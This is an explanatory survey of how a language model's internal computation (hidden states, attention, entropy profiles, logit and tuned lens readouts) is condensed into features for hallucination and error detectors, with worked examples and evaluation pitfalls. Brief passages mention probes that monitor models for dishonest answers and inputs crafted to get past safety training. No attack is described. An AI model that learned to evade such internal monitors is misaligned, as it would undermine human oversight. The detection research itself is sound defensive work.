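# Summarising a language model's computation as features that explain and classify its predictions

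## What a model computes during one prediction, and why it is summarised

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. To predict a single token, it computes millions of intermediate numbers that don't appear in its output. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can save these numbers. Researchers can condense them into a list of a few dozen to a few thousand values that describes how the model arrived at a particular prediction. Some researchers read the list directly, for instance to compare how a model handles different tasks. Others pass it to a much smaller program that estimates whether the prediction is wrong.

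Much of this work aims to detect hallucinations, which are outputs that are false or that the given source does not support. A hallucinated answer can read as smoothly as a correct one, but if the computation behind it differs in some regular way, a detector could find the error without looking anything up.

### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's parts in the order they act.

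Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits the text into tokens, here five, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. The vectors all have the same length, which is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of the studies. A stack of layers then revises each token's vector, called its hidden state, one layer at a time. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and current models have from 12 to more than 100, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers.

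A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes two corrections and adds them on, so that the vector leaving layer l is

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

where A comes from the layer's attention heads and F from its feedforward block. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because everything enters by addition, the last hidden state equals the original embedding plus every correction along the way, and one can ask how much any single part contributed to the output.

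Information moves between tokens only through attention heads. A head computes a query vector from the current token's hidden state, and a key vector from the hidden state of the current token and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result (after one more matrix multiplication) to the residual stream. At the token "is", a head might put a weight of 0.7 on "France" and spread the other 0.3 over the remaining tokens, which would carry information about France to the position where the model predicts the name of a city.

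The feedforward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Ferrando and colleagues describe one interpretation in which the first matrix is a bank of pattern detectors, and each detector that responds adds its own fixed vector to the stream.

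A mixture-of-experts layer has many parallel feedforward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) work with the open model OLMoE, whose router picks 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for every token.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

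A forward pass is one run of the model, from input tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. To write an answer, the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs again, so an answer of fifty tokens takes fifty passes. "One prediction" can therefore mean a single token or a complete answer, and the studies differ on which they describe.

### The internal record and the summary vector

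The internal record is everything a forward pass exposes: the hidden states, the attention weights, any router's outputs, and the intermediate predictions made by applying the output layer to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. The record is large. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B come to 32 × 4,096 × 100, or about 13 million numbers. Each of its 1,024 attention heads adds 5,050 weights, about 5 million in all. Fonseca and colleagues studied answers of at most 65 tokens and still used about 1.7 terabytes of disk space, mostly for raw files from generation.

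The record of a model's computation is hard to use partly because it is large. It also grows with the text, so prompts of different lengths give records of different shapes, but an ordinary classifier needs inputs of one shape. A single entry also means little by itself. The 2,107th number in a hidden state has no agreed interpretation, and it doesn't correspond to the 2,107th number in another model's hidden state.

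A summary vector avoids the first problem, and sometimes the second. It is a fixed-length list of numbers computed from the internal record of one prediction. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as two functions. A summary function φ turns a record of any size into a vector x, and a classifier f turns x into a verdict. In that paper, the record is an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced which others, and the verdict is "correct" or "incorrect" for one step of reasoning. A researcher can also skip the classifier and plot the vectors or measure the distances between them.

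The summary function can be simple. *Grounding Probes* (2026) averages the hidden states at one layer over the tokens of the response. This gives between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the model but not on the length of the response. Logistic regression then computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the response is a hallucination. A small classifier that takes hidden states as input in this way is called a probe. *CrossHallu* (2026) joins measurements of hidden states, attention and token probabilities end to end to form its vector.

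### Entropy, a summary in one number

The summary that recurs most often in this literature condenses a whole probability distribution into one value. The Shannon entropy of a distribution with probabilities pᵢ is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Suppose a model has four candidate tokens. If it gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, the highest value that four options allow. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first term contributes 0.030 and the other three 0.046 each, for a total of about 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of candidates: 4 in the first case and 1.18 in the second. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the ceiling is 11.5 nats.

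Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entropy-Lens* why entropy suits token distributions and a mean or variance does not. Those statistics require ordered values, and the tokens of a vocabulary have no order. Entropy depends only on the set of probabilities, so shuffling the vocabulary leaves it unchanged. This is also its main weakness as an error signal, because it cannot distinguish a confident mistake from confident knowledge. A model that puts 0.97 on "Paris" can have the same entropy as one that puts 0.97 on "Lyon".

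### What people want to classify, and how they score it

The most common task is to estimate whether a model's reply to a question is false. A finer-grained task is to find hallucinated spans, the words within an answer that have no support. This is harder. Fonseca and colleagues' best average AUROC (a score, defined below, on which guessing gets 0.5) was 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for single tokens.

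Zhao and colleagues look for faulty steps in written-out reasoning. In one example, a model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14, ignoring the remaining bracket. Other targets are unrelated to truth. Ali and colleagues ask whether the summary reveals the type of task, such as generative or syntactic. Security researchers would like to recognise manipulated inputs, such as prompts written to get a model past its safety training.

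A detector usually outputs a score, and a user chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose it scores two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it raises an alarm for one wrong answer and one right one.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that really are errors, here 1 in 2.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of correct cases that the detector flags anyway, here 1 in 3.
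- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct case. Of the six possible pairs in the example, five are in the right order, which gives 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Nearly every paper reports AUROC, which can make a detector look more useful than it is when errors are rare. Zhao and colleagues reach an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic problems, but only 1.2% of the reasoning steps in that dataset are wrong. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of the errors, the detector also flags 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of about 120 errors and flag about 3,660 correct steps, so about 3% of the flagged steps would be errors.

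### Three kinds of access

Methods differ in how much of the record they use. Some use only the output probabilities, and others feed raw hidden states to a probe. A third group computes designed summaries, which are numbers a researcher chooses in advance to describe some aspect of the process, such as how sharply attention concentrates or how evenly the router spreads tokens over experts.

Papers use different labels for these groups. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) applies "gray-box" to methods that see only token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues call those methods black-box, use "gray-box" for probes on hidden states and reserve "white-box" for their own graphs. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, classes both probes and designed internal features as white-box. This last grouping best reflects who can use each method.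 Commercial services often return token probabilities, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), but hidden states and attention weights are usually available only to someone who hosts the model, so probes and designed features require the same access.

In principle, the model's internal state must hold at least as much information as its output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes what information is lost between the two. Adding the corrections together hides which head or block made each one. The rescaling before the output layer discards the length of the hidden state. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. A method that reads only a later stage cannot recover the information lost before it.

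Their measurements suggest that a detector gains only a little from the extra information. They trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct, starting with features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers and adding deeper features in stages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.884 with token probabilities, to 0.908 with hidden states, and to 0.910 with the separate corrections of heads and blocks. For Llama 3.1 8B, all the added features together raised it from 0.882 to 0.900. On multiple-choice questions, there was almost no improvement. The hidden states helped most with errors that the model had made confidently, where output entropy is least informative.

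*PARALLAX* (2026) reports much worse results for output probabilities. Token log-probabilities separated hallucinated from grounded responses with an AUROC of 0.54 on one benchmark and 0.51 on another, barely better than chance. The difference is probably due in part to the inputs, since Liang and colleagues gave their classifiers many features, including those from repeated sampling. Most of the internal-state detectors that *PARALLAX* compared also performed near chance, and only two independent methods did consistently better than chance.

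A probe on raw hidden states can work very well. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for regularised logistic regression across three models and three datasets, in a controlled setting with paired factual and hallucinated examples. But such probes have the same drawbacks as the raw state. The best layer was the 14th in one model, the 16th in another and the 18th in the third, so each model needs a newly fitted probe. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, finds that detectors using internal signals often depend on one architecture, layer or checkpoint. Zhao and colleagues also object that such a probe can detect an error but cannot explain why the computation went wrong.

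A designed summary is meant to address these complaints. It has fewer numbers, each with a stated meaning that is the same for every prompt. Sometimes that meaning also holds across models. Ali and colleagues compared twelve models, from 100 million to 9 billion parameters, by the entropy of the intermediate prediction at each layer, although the models' hidden states differ in length and have no common coordinates.

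A summary loses whatever information its designer leaves out. When Lee and colleagues reduced each hidden state to its position along the line from the average factual example to the average hallucinated one, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.834. They had derived that line from labelled data for this task, and a general-purpose statistic is less likely to preserve the signal.

In other comparisons, the summaries do better. Fonseca and colleagues withheld the raw states from their classifier and gave it 1,360 numbers per token for OLMoE and 4,470 for a larger model. For whole answers, it averaged 0.882 and 0.912, compared with 0.851 and 0.901 for HaluNet, a neural detector that uses hidden states directly. However, they had to rebuild HaluNet from its published description. The gap is much larger in Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic test, where probes on a step's average hidden state scored about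 0.54 and the graph summary scored 0.92.

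## Turning internal records of varying size into one vector and a decision

For a text of 100 tokens, the internal record of Llama 3.1 8B includes about 13.1 million hidden-state numbers and, if the attention maps are stored as full squares, 10.2 million attention weights. Almost half of those weights are zero because no token attends to a later one. At 200 tokens, the hidden-state numbers double to 26.2 million and the attention weights quadruple to 41 million. A classifier such as logistic regression has one weight for each input, so it needs the same number of inputs for every text.

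A model's internal records are large enough that storage alone is a problem. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Token Probes* that the hidden states for one 512-token answer from a 50-layer model take up about 0.2 gigabytes, so a training batch of 64 answers needs about 12.8 gigabytes. Researchers therefore shrink the records across tokens, layers and heads.

### Reducing over tokens

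Only the number of tokens varies between texts, so pooling, the reduction over tokens, is the only reduction that is always required. Suppose one entry of the hidden state at one layer has the values 0.2, 0.1, 3.0, 0.3 and 0.4 over five tokens.

| Reduction | Result | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.4 | Whatever attention did not carry to the final position |
| Mean | 0.8 | Token order; a brief spike also shrinks as the text grows |
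| Maximum | 3.0 | Token order and how long the signal lasted; one outlier sets the value |
| First two and last two tokens, joined | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | Everything in the middle, here the spike |

One compromise, included in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), is a rolling version that averages over a short window and keeps the highest average. With a window of two tokens, the example gives 1.65.

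With the maximum, it matters whether pooling or scoring comes first. Suppose a probe subtracts the second entry of a hidden state from the first, and two tokens have the states (3, 3) and (1, 0). Their scores are 0 and 1, so the highest token score is 1. Taking the maximum of each entry first gives (3, 3), which scores 0. Pooling this way can also combine entries from different tokens into a state that the model never had. With the mean and a linear probe, the order doesn't matter, because the score of the average equals the average of the scores.

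No pooling rule works best in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for themes in sentences, the last token worked best for environmental themes, and the maximum worked best for social and governance themes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But that experiment fitted its probe at the last token and then applied it to every token, so it doesn't test a probe fitted for max pooling.

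Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) reported the largest gap in *Knowing Before Answering*, where they predicted whether a set of retrieved documents was sufficient to answer a question. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct and five documents, accuracy was 0.858 using the last token of the prompt and 0.637 using the mean over all document tokens. With twenty documents, the accuracies were 0.821 and 0.454. The prompt's layout probably explains part of the gap, because the documents came before the question and their hidden states therefore could not contain any information about it.

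Pooling can also make the vector depend on the length of the text. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines pairs of texts that differ only in a final "Yes" or "No". Both texts have identical hidden states up to that word, so the difference between their means is the difference between their last hidden states divided by the number of tokens. For the same difference in last states, a 40-token claim gives a difference vector one quarter the size of a 10-token claim's. This matters because response length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.63 in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026).

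### Reducing over layers and heads

For a single token, keeping one layer of Llama 3.1 8B instead of all of them reduces the record from 131,072 numbers to 4,096, but loses any information about how the state changed across layers. One layer was usually enough in Huq and colleagues' validation tests. Using all layers left accuracy unchanged at 0.90 for Granite-3.1-8B and 0.91 for Qwen3-4B, but raised it from 0.73 to 0.78 for the small base model OLMo-2-1B.

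It is hard to know which layer to keep. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used questions about films to train a separate probe for every layer at each of six token positions. The best combination for Mistral-7B was layer 14 at the first token of the answer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the same combination scored about 0.07 AUROC below each model's best. A researcher can instead select several layers by a rule. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) average the states of factual tokens and hallucinated tokens separately at each layer, then keep the layers where the two averages differ most in direction.

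If each layer supplies a single number, such as an entropy, a researcher can reduce the list further to its slope or its area (here, the sum of its values). These statistics can miss differences between lists. For example, the entropies 6, 6, 3, 0, 0 and 8, 2, 5, 0, 0 both add up to 15, and the best-fitting line through each falls by 1.8 per layer, but only in the second list does the entropy rise at the third layer.

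Measurements from attention heads can also be kept separate or averaged together. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely each head spreads its attention, averages the result over tokens, and tries both options. Keeping the heads separate gives one number per head, which would be 1,024 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging the heads gives a single number, which is the same for two heads at 0.1 and 0.9 as for two heads at 0.5. This average still reached an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets without any training. A classifier trained on the separate heads did better than the average on the kind of data it was trained on, but not on other kinds.

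### Scaling and the number of features

The numbers in a summary vector can have very different ranges. An entropy lies between 0 and about 12, a share lies between 0 and 1, and a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Without rescaling, the large entries dominate any method based on distances or on total variation. The differences in range also distort logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, because a feature with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

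The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, but outliers distort the result. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 39, so the first four values become almost indistinguishable, between −0.54 and −0.46. Subtracting the median, 3, and dividing by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data, here 2) turns them into −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The outlier becomes 48.5, which a researcher can reduce to a fixed limit. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, use a version of this with a limit of 6. They calculate the medians and ranges from the training data only, so that the test cases don't influence the scaling.

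A longer vector can be worse because it makes overfitting easier. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit any labels, including random ones, on almost any set of up to 4,097 examples. A perfect score on a training set of that size therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything beyond accidents of the sample.

LOTUS, a detector by Sharma and colleagues, takes hidden states from nine layers. It records the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles of each hidden-state entry over the answer, along with the same two percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives about 176,000 numbers per answer. LOTUS reduces them to 896 by keeping the directions that preserve most of the variation, which it finds without labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, logistic regression did worse with all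 896 numbers (AUROC 0.794) than with only the 256 that describe changes between layers (0.831). A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, reached 0.892 with all 896.

Performance also drops when labels are scarce. On a reading-comprehension dataset, LOTUS's score fell from 0.825 to 0.685 when the researchers kept only 5% of the training questions.

### Splits and labels

Many datasets contain several sampled answers to each question. If a researcher splits the answers at random, the training and test sets will usually both contain answers to the same question. With ten answers per question and three quarters of the answers in training, the chance of this for any given question is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or 94%. A detector can then score well by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong, without learning anything about individual answers.

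Sharma and colleagues measured how much this inflates results by running the same detectors with both kinds of split. HARP, which applies a small neural network to part of the last layer's hidden state, scored 0.810 on one dataset with a split by answer and 0.677 with a split by question. LOTUS fell from 0.911 to 0.793 on the same data. These drops are larger than most of the improvements that papers report over one another.

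Even with a question-level split, a detector can get a high AUROC by separating hard questions from easy ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore add a test that compares only answers to the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score would get 0.5 on this test. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, HARP dropped from 0.775 to 0.678 under this test, and LOTUS from 0.878 to 0.821.

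The labels themselves come from three main sources.

- **Answer keys** are cheap, but the comparison is crude. An exact-match rule would mark "JFK" wrong if the key has "John F. Kennedy". Sharma and colleagues use looser rules based on word overlap and on a trained similarity score, and acknowledge that the labels inherit the biases of those measures.
- **Human annotators** can judge free text, but they are slow and expensive, and some answers need an expert. Ostmeier and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly calculates an aspirin dose for a feverish patient weighing 24 kg. The weight implies a child, and doctors avoid giving aspirin to children with fever.
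- **Model judges** scale easily, but they can introduce hidden errors. Where the judge makes systematic mistakes, the detector learns to predict the judge's verdict.

A researcher can also build the test cases so that the label is known in advance, as Huq and colleagues did.

### Hidden states, feedforward outputs and attention compared

Huq and colleagues took 2,391 questions from three public datasets and wrote three prompts for each, 7,173 in total. Every prompt had five documents. In the first version one document contained the answer, in the second none did, and in the third two documents gave conflicting answers. The researchers replaced the names with invented ones so that a model could not answer from memory, and they kept all three versions of a question on the same side of the split.

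They then ran 16 models, from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, and recorded three kinds of feature at every layer before the model wrote anything: the hidden state of the last prompt token, the feedforward block's output at that token, and seven statistics of the attention from that token to the documents, such as its entropy and the share that went to the top document. They used logistic regression on the scaled features to predict which of the three situations applied, choosing the layer that did best on separate validation data.

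Accuracy on the 1,435 test prompts ranged from 0.69 for the smallest model to 0.91 for two of the larger ones, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Hidden states were the best features in almost every model, followed by feedforward outputs and then attention. The best layer was usually near the middle of the network. A text-only baseline scored 0.356, and probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.332, so neither the vocabulary of the prompts nor the number of features explains the accuracy.

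The ranking makes sense, because the hidden state already includes everything that earlier attention heads and feedforward blocks have added. But the hidden state's lead over the feedforward outputs was small. When the researchers combined the three best layers, the two kinds of feature stayed within 0.02 of each other in all three models tested, and joining both kinds at a single layer helped little. The comparison with attention is also uneven, because each layer supplied seven attention statistics and hundreds or thousands of hidden-state numbers. The result is therefore better evidence about those seven statistics than about attention in general.

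The classifier's accuracy fell when the question came before the documents. With Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracy of a classifier trained on five documents also dropped from 0.838 to 0.675 when it was tested on twenty.

### Learning from errors or only from normal cases

All the trained classifiers so far are supervised, meaning that they learn from examples of both right and wrong answers. The alternative is to describe normal cases and flag whatever lies far from them. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

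d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the new summary vector, μ the average of the normal ones, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If normal answers have an average entropy of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an answer at 3.5 has a distance of 3.

Such a detector needs no examples of failure and can in principle catch new kinds of failure. But it measures only distance from the average, so it may flag a correct answer in a rare language and miss a confident mistake about a familiar topic. The method also needs short vectors, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer normal cases than features.

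Labels help a great deal when the test data resemble the training data. Sharma and colleagues compared LOTUS with six methods that use no hallucination labels. Most of the six measure uncertainty or disagreement between sampled answers and don't model normal cases. LOTUS beat the best of them by 0.13 to 0.22 AUROC in each of eight settings. The advantage of labels can disappear on unfamiliar data. Ostmeier and colleagues' untrained attention average scored 0.736, about the same as the 0.739 scored by a hidden-state probe they trained on one domain and tested on another.

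Even a few examples of failure can be useful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 or more positive examples, the benefit of the extra negatives almost vanished. The researchers note that spam is an easy concept for a language model. Subtler failures may therefore need more examples.

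### Summaries learned from the whole array

A researcher can also let training decide how to pool. In attention pooling, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares with fixed rules, the probe learns one vector q that decides how much each token counts and another vector v that scores it:

score = Σₜ wₜ (v · hₜ), with w = softmax(q · h₁, …, q · h_T)

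where hₜ is the hidden state of token t and T the number of tokens. If q is zero, every token counts equally and the result is the mean. If q strongly favours one token, the result is close to that token's score. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) applies learned weights twice, first over the tokens within each layer and then over the layers.

ACT-ViT, the detector that Bar-Shalom and colleagues introduced, goes further and treats the whole record of hidden states as an image. Layers and tokens correspond to the height and width of the picture, and the entries of the hidden state take the place of the red, green and blue values of a pixel. The method has three steps:

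1. Max pooling shrinks the grid to 8 layers by 100 tokens, whatever its original size.
2. A matrix specific to each language model converts the hidden states to a common length.
3. A small transformer of a type designed for images divides the grid into patches and combines them into one score.

Because only the second step depends on the language model, the researchers could train one detector, ACT-ViT, on three models and five datasets together. It beat the best single-position probe in 14 of the 15 model-dataset combinations, by 0.028 AUROC on average across all 15. The network's design mattered, since a plain neural network on the same pooled grid often did worse than the probe. For a model that ACT-ViT had not been trained on, the researchers retrained only the conversion matrix, and the detector still beat the probes and probability scores in 13 of 15 cases.

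One of its designers, writing as ffabffrasca in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, argues that internal records are structured objects and that networks should be built around that structure. Results from Sharma and colleagues suggest that such networks have a modest benefit over designed statistics. They retrained ACT-ViT on their own data, with 20 token positions because the answers were short, and LOTUS scored higher in six of eight settings. LOTUS's largest lead was 0.050 and ACT-ViT's was 0.031. ACT-ViT did better on the largest dataset, but LOTUS needed about a quarter of the storage. A vector of 320 numbers, using the maximum alone, stayed within 0.01 of the full LOTUS vector's score.

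Token order also seems to add little. When Sharma and colleagues split each answer into up to eight consecutive pieces and summarised each piece separately, the largest improvement was 0.004. But their answers had at most 64 tokens, and order could matter more in long chains of reasoning. ACT-ViT also lacks the stated meanings that designed features have.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the errors at a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 90 wrong answers. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 correct ones, which makes 990 false alarms. Precision is 90 / 1,080, or 8.3%, so eleven of every twelve alarms are false. In general,

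precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of answers that are wrong, R the share of errors caught and F the false positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same detector would have a precision of 90%. Researchers often use balanced test sets, as Tyagi and Heimersheim do, and for that reason they also report how many positive cases a probe catches at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a detector that still caught 90 of the 100 errors would raise 99 false alarms, and its precision would be 48%.

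Gupta and Buscaldi ran into this problem when they tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. In one of their test sets, only 2.4% of the tokens were starting points. Their simplest detector had an AUROC of 0.90, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all thresholds, was 0.33, compared with 0.024 for guessing.

Whether 8.3% precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it blocks the answer, users lose 990 correct answers to avoid 90 wrong ones. If it sends the answer to a human reviewer, the detector is more useful. Reviewers would find 90 errors in the 1,080 flagged answers, compared with about 11 in the same number chosen at random. Mason and Anand evaluate detectors this way, fixing the share of answers that reviewers check at 10%, 20% or 30%. At each level, the entropy of the model's token probabilities outperformed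 features of the text by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

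## Reading the next-token prediction at every layer

A language model applies its unembedding matrix only to the output of the last layer, but a researcher can apply the same matrix to the output of layer 5 or layer 20. The result is a layer readout, a next-token distribution decoded from an intermediate hidden state. A model with 32 layers gives 32 readouts per forward pass, which show how the candidates for the next token change from layer to layer.

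### The logit lens

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about GPT-2. For the hidden state hₗ after layer l, it computes

qₗ = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling step that the model itself applies before its output. The final hidden state equals hₗ plus everything that the later layers add. The logit lens leaves out that second part, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

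In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early readouts were often wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", they favoured "enormous" and "massive". After "We train GPT-3, an aut", they favoured the ending of "autoreceptor" before later layers settled on "autoregressive". The very first layers sometimes gave nonsense. By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction was usually among the leading candidates. In one exception, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers.

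In principle, a layer could rotate every vector and the next layer could undo the rotation, which would leave the output unchanged but make the readout between them meaningless. The post gives two reasons why models don't do this. Each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same format is the default. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. But the post warns that hidden states probably contain information that no list of next-token scores can show.

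A more basic problem is that the logit lens fails at many layers of some later models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

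They also measured a systematic bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If p gives two tokens 0.5 each and q gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.21 bits. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. To measure bias, the researchers averaged the final predictions over many positions in a text, averaged the readouts over the same positions, and compared the two averages. An unbiased lens could be wrong at individual positions but would give each token the right probability overall. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the readout gives tokens one sixteenth of the probability they should have, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts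 them. By comparison, the bias between the final predictions of two models of very different sizes, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, was 0.0068 bits.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. One is that the later layers' additions don't average to zero. Suppose hidden states have two entries. Ignoring the rescaling, the score for "Paris" is the sum of both entries, and the score for "Lyon" is twice the first entry. A hidden state of (1, 0) scores "Paris" at 1 and "Lyon" at 2, so the readout gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.73. If the later layers add (0, 2) to almost every hidden state, the model's final scores will be 3 for "Paris" and 2 for "Lyon". The other cause is that the format of the hidden states drifts from layer to layer, partly because a few entries with very large values appear at only some layers.

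The tuned lens corrects both by learning a matrix Mₗ and a constant vector bₗ for each layer:

qₗ = softmax(U · norm(Mₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts Mₗ and bₗ to minimise the average of D(p ‖ qₗ), where p is the model's final distribution. The lens starts out identical to the logit lens. The training target is the model's own output, so training needs no labelled data and doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't use. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and takes less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

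The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its readouts predicted text better in every model tested. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens uses the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's predictions, and erased them one at a time. Directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

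However, a lens trained to predict the final output may miss the steps that lead to it. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) relays this objection from the designers of another lens, who observed that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate steps. An early tuned readout of "Paris" could mean either that the model has already found the answer or that the hidden state contains clues from which a matrix can predict it.

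Early readouts also depend on how the lens is built. Pettyjohn and colleagues restrict Mₗ to the identity matrix plus a low-rank correction. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this needs about 3% as many trainable values as a full matrix. The saving let them train 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering the outputs of attention and feedforward blocks as well as the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the restricted and full lenses agreed on the top token at 89% of positions in the last layer, but at only 57% in the first. Both had the same training target, so the first-layer disagreement comes from the lens rather than the model.

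### From readouts to an entropy profile

A layer readout for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 probabilities, more than the hidden state it came from. Ali and colleagues therefore reduce each readout to its entropy. The list of these entropies, in layer order, is the entropy profile:

(H(q₁), H(q₂), …, H(q_L))

where L is the number of layers. The method, called Entropy-Lens, uses the logit lens and needs no training. Here is an invented example for "The capital of France is", with four layers and four possible tokens:

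| Layer | "a" | "located" | "Lyon" | "Paris" | Entropy (nats) | Change | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.4 | +1.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The profile (0.2, 1.4, 0.7, 0.2) shows that the distribution widened and then narrowed, but not that layer 1 favoured "a" and layer 4 favoured "Paris".

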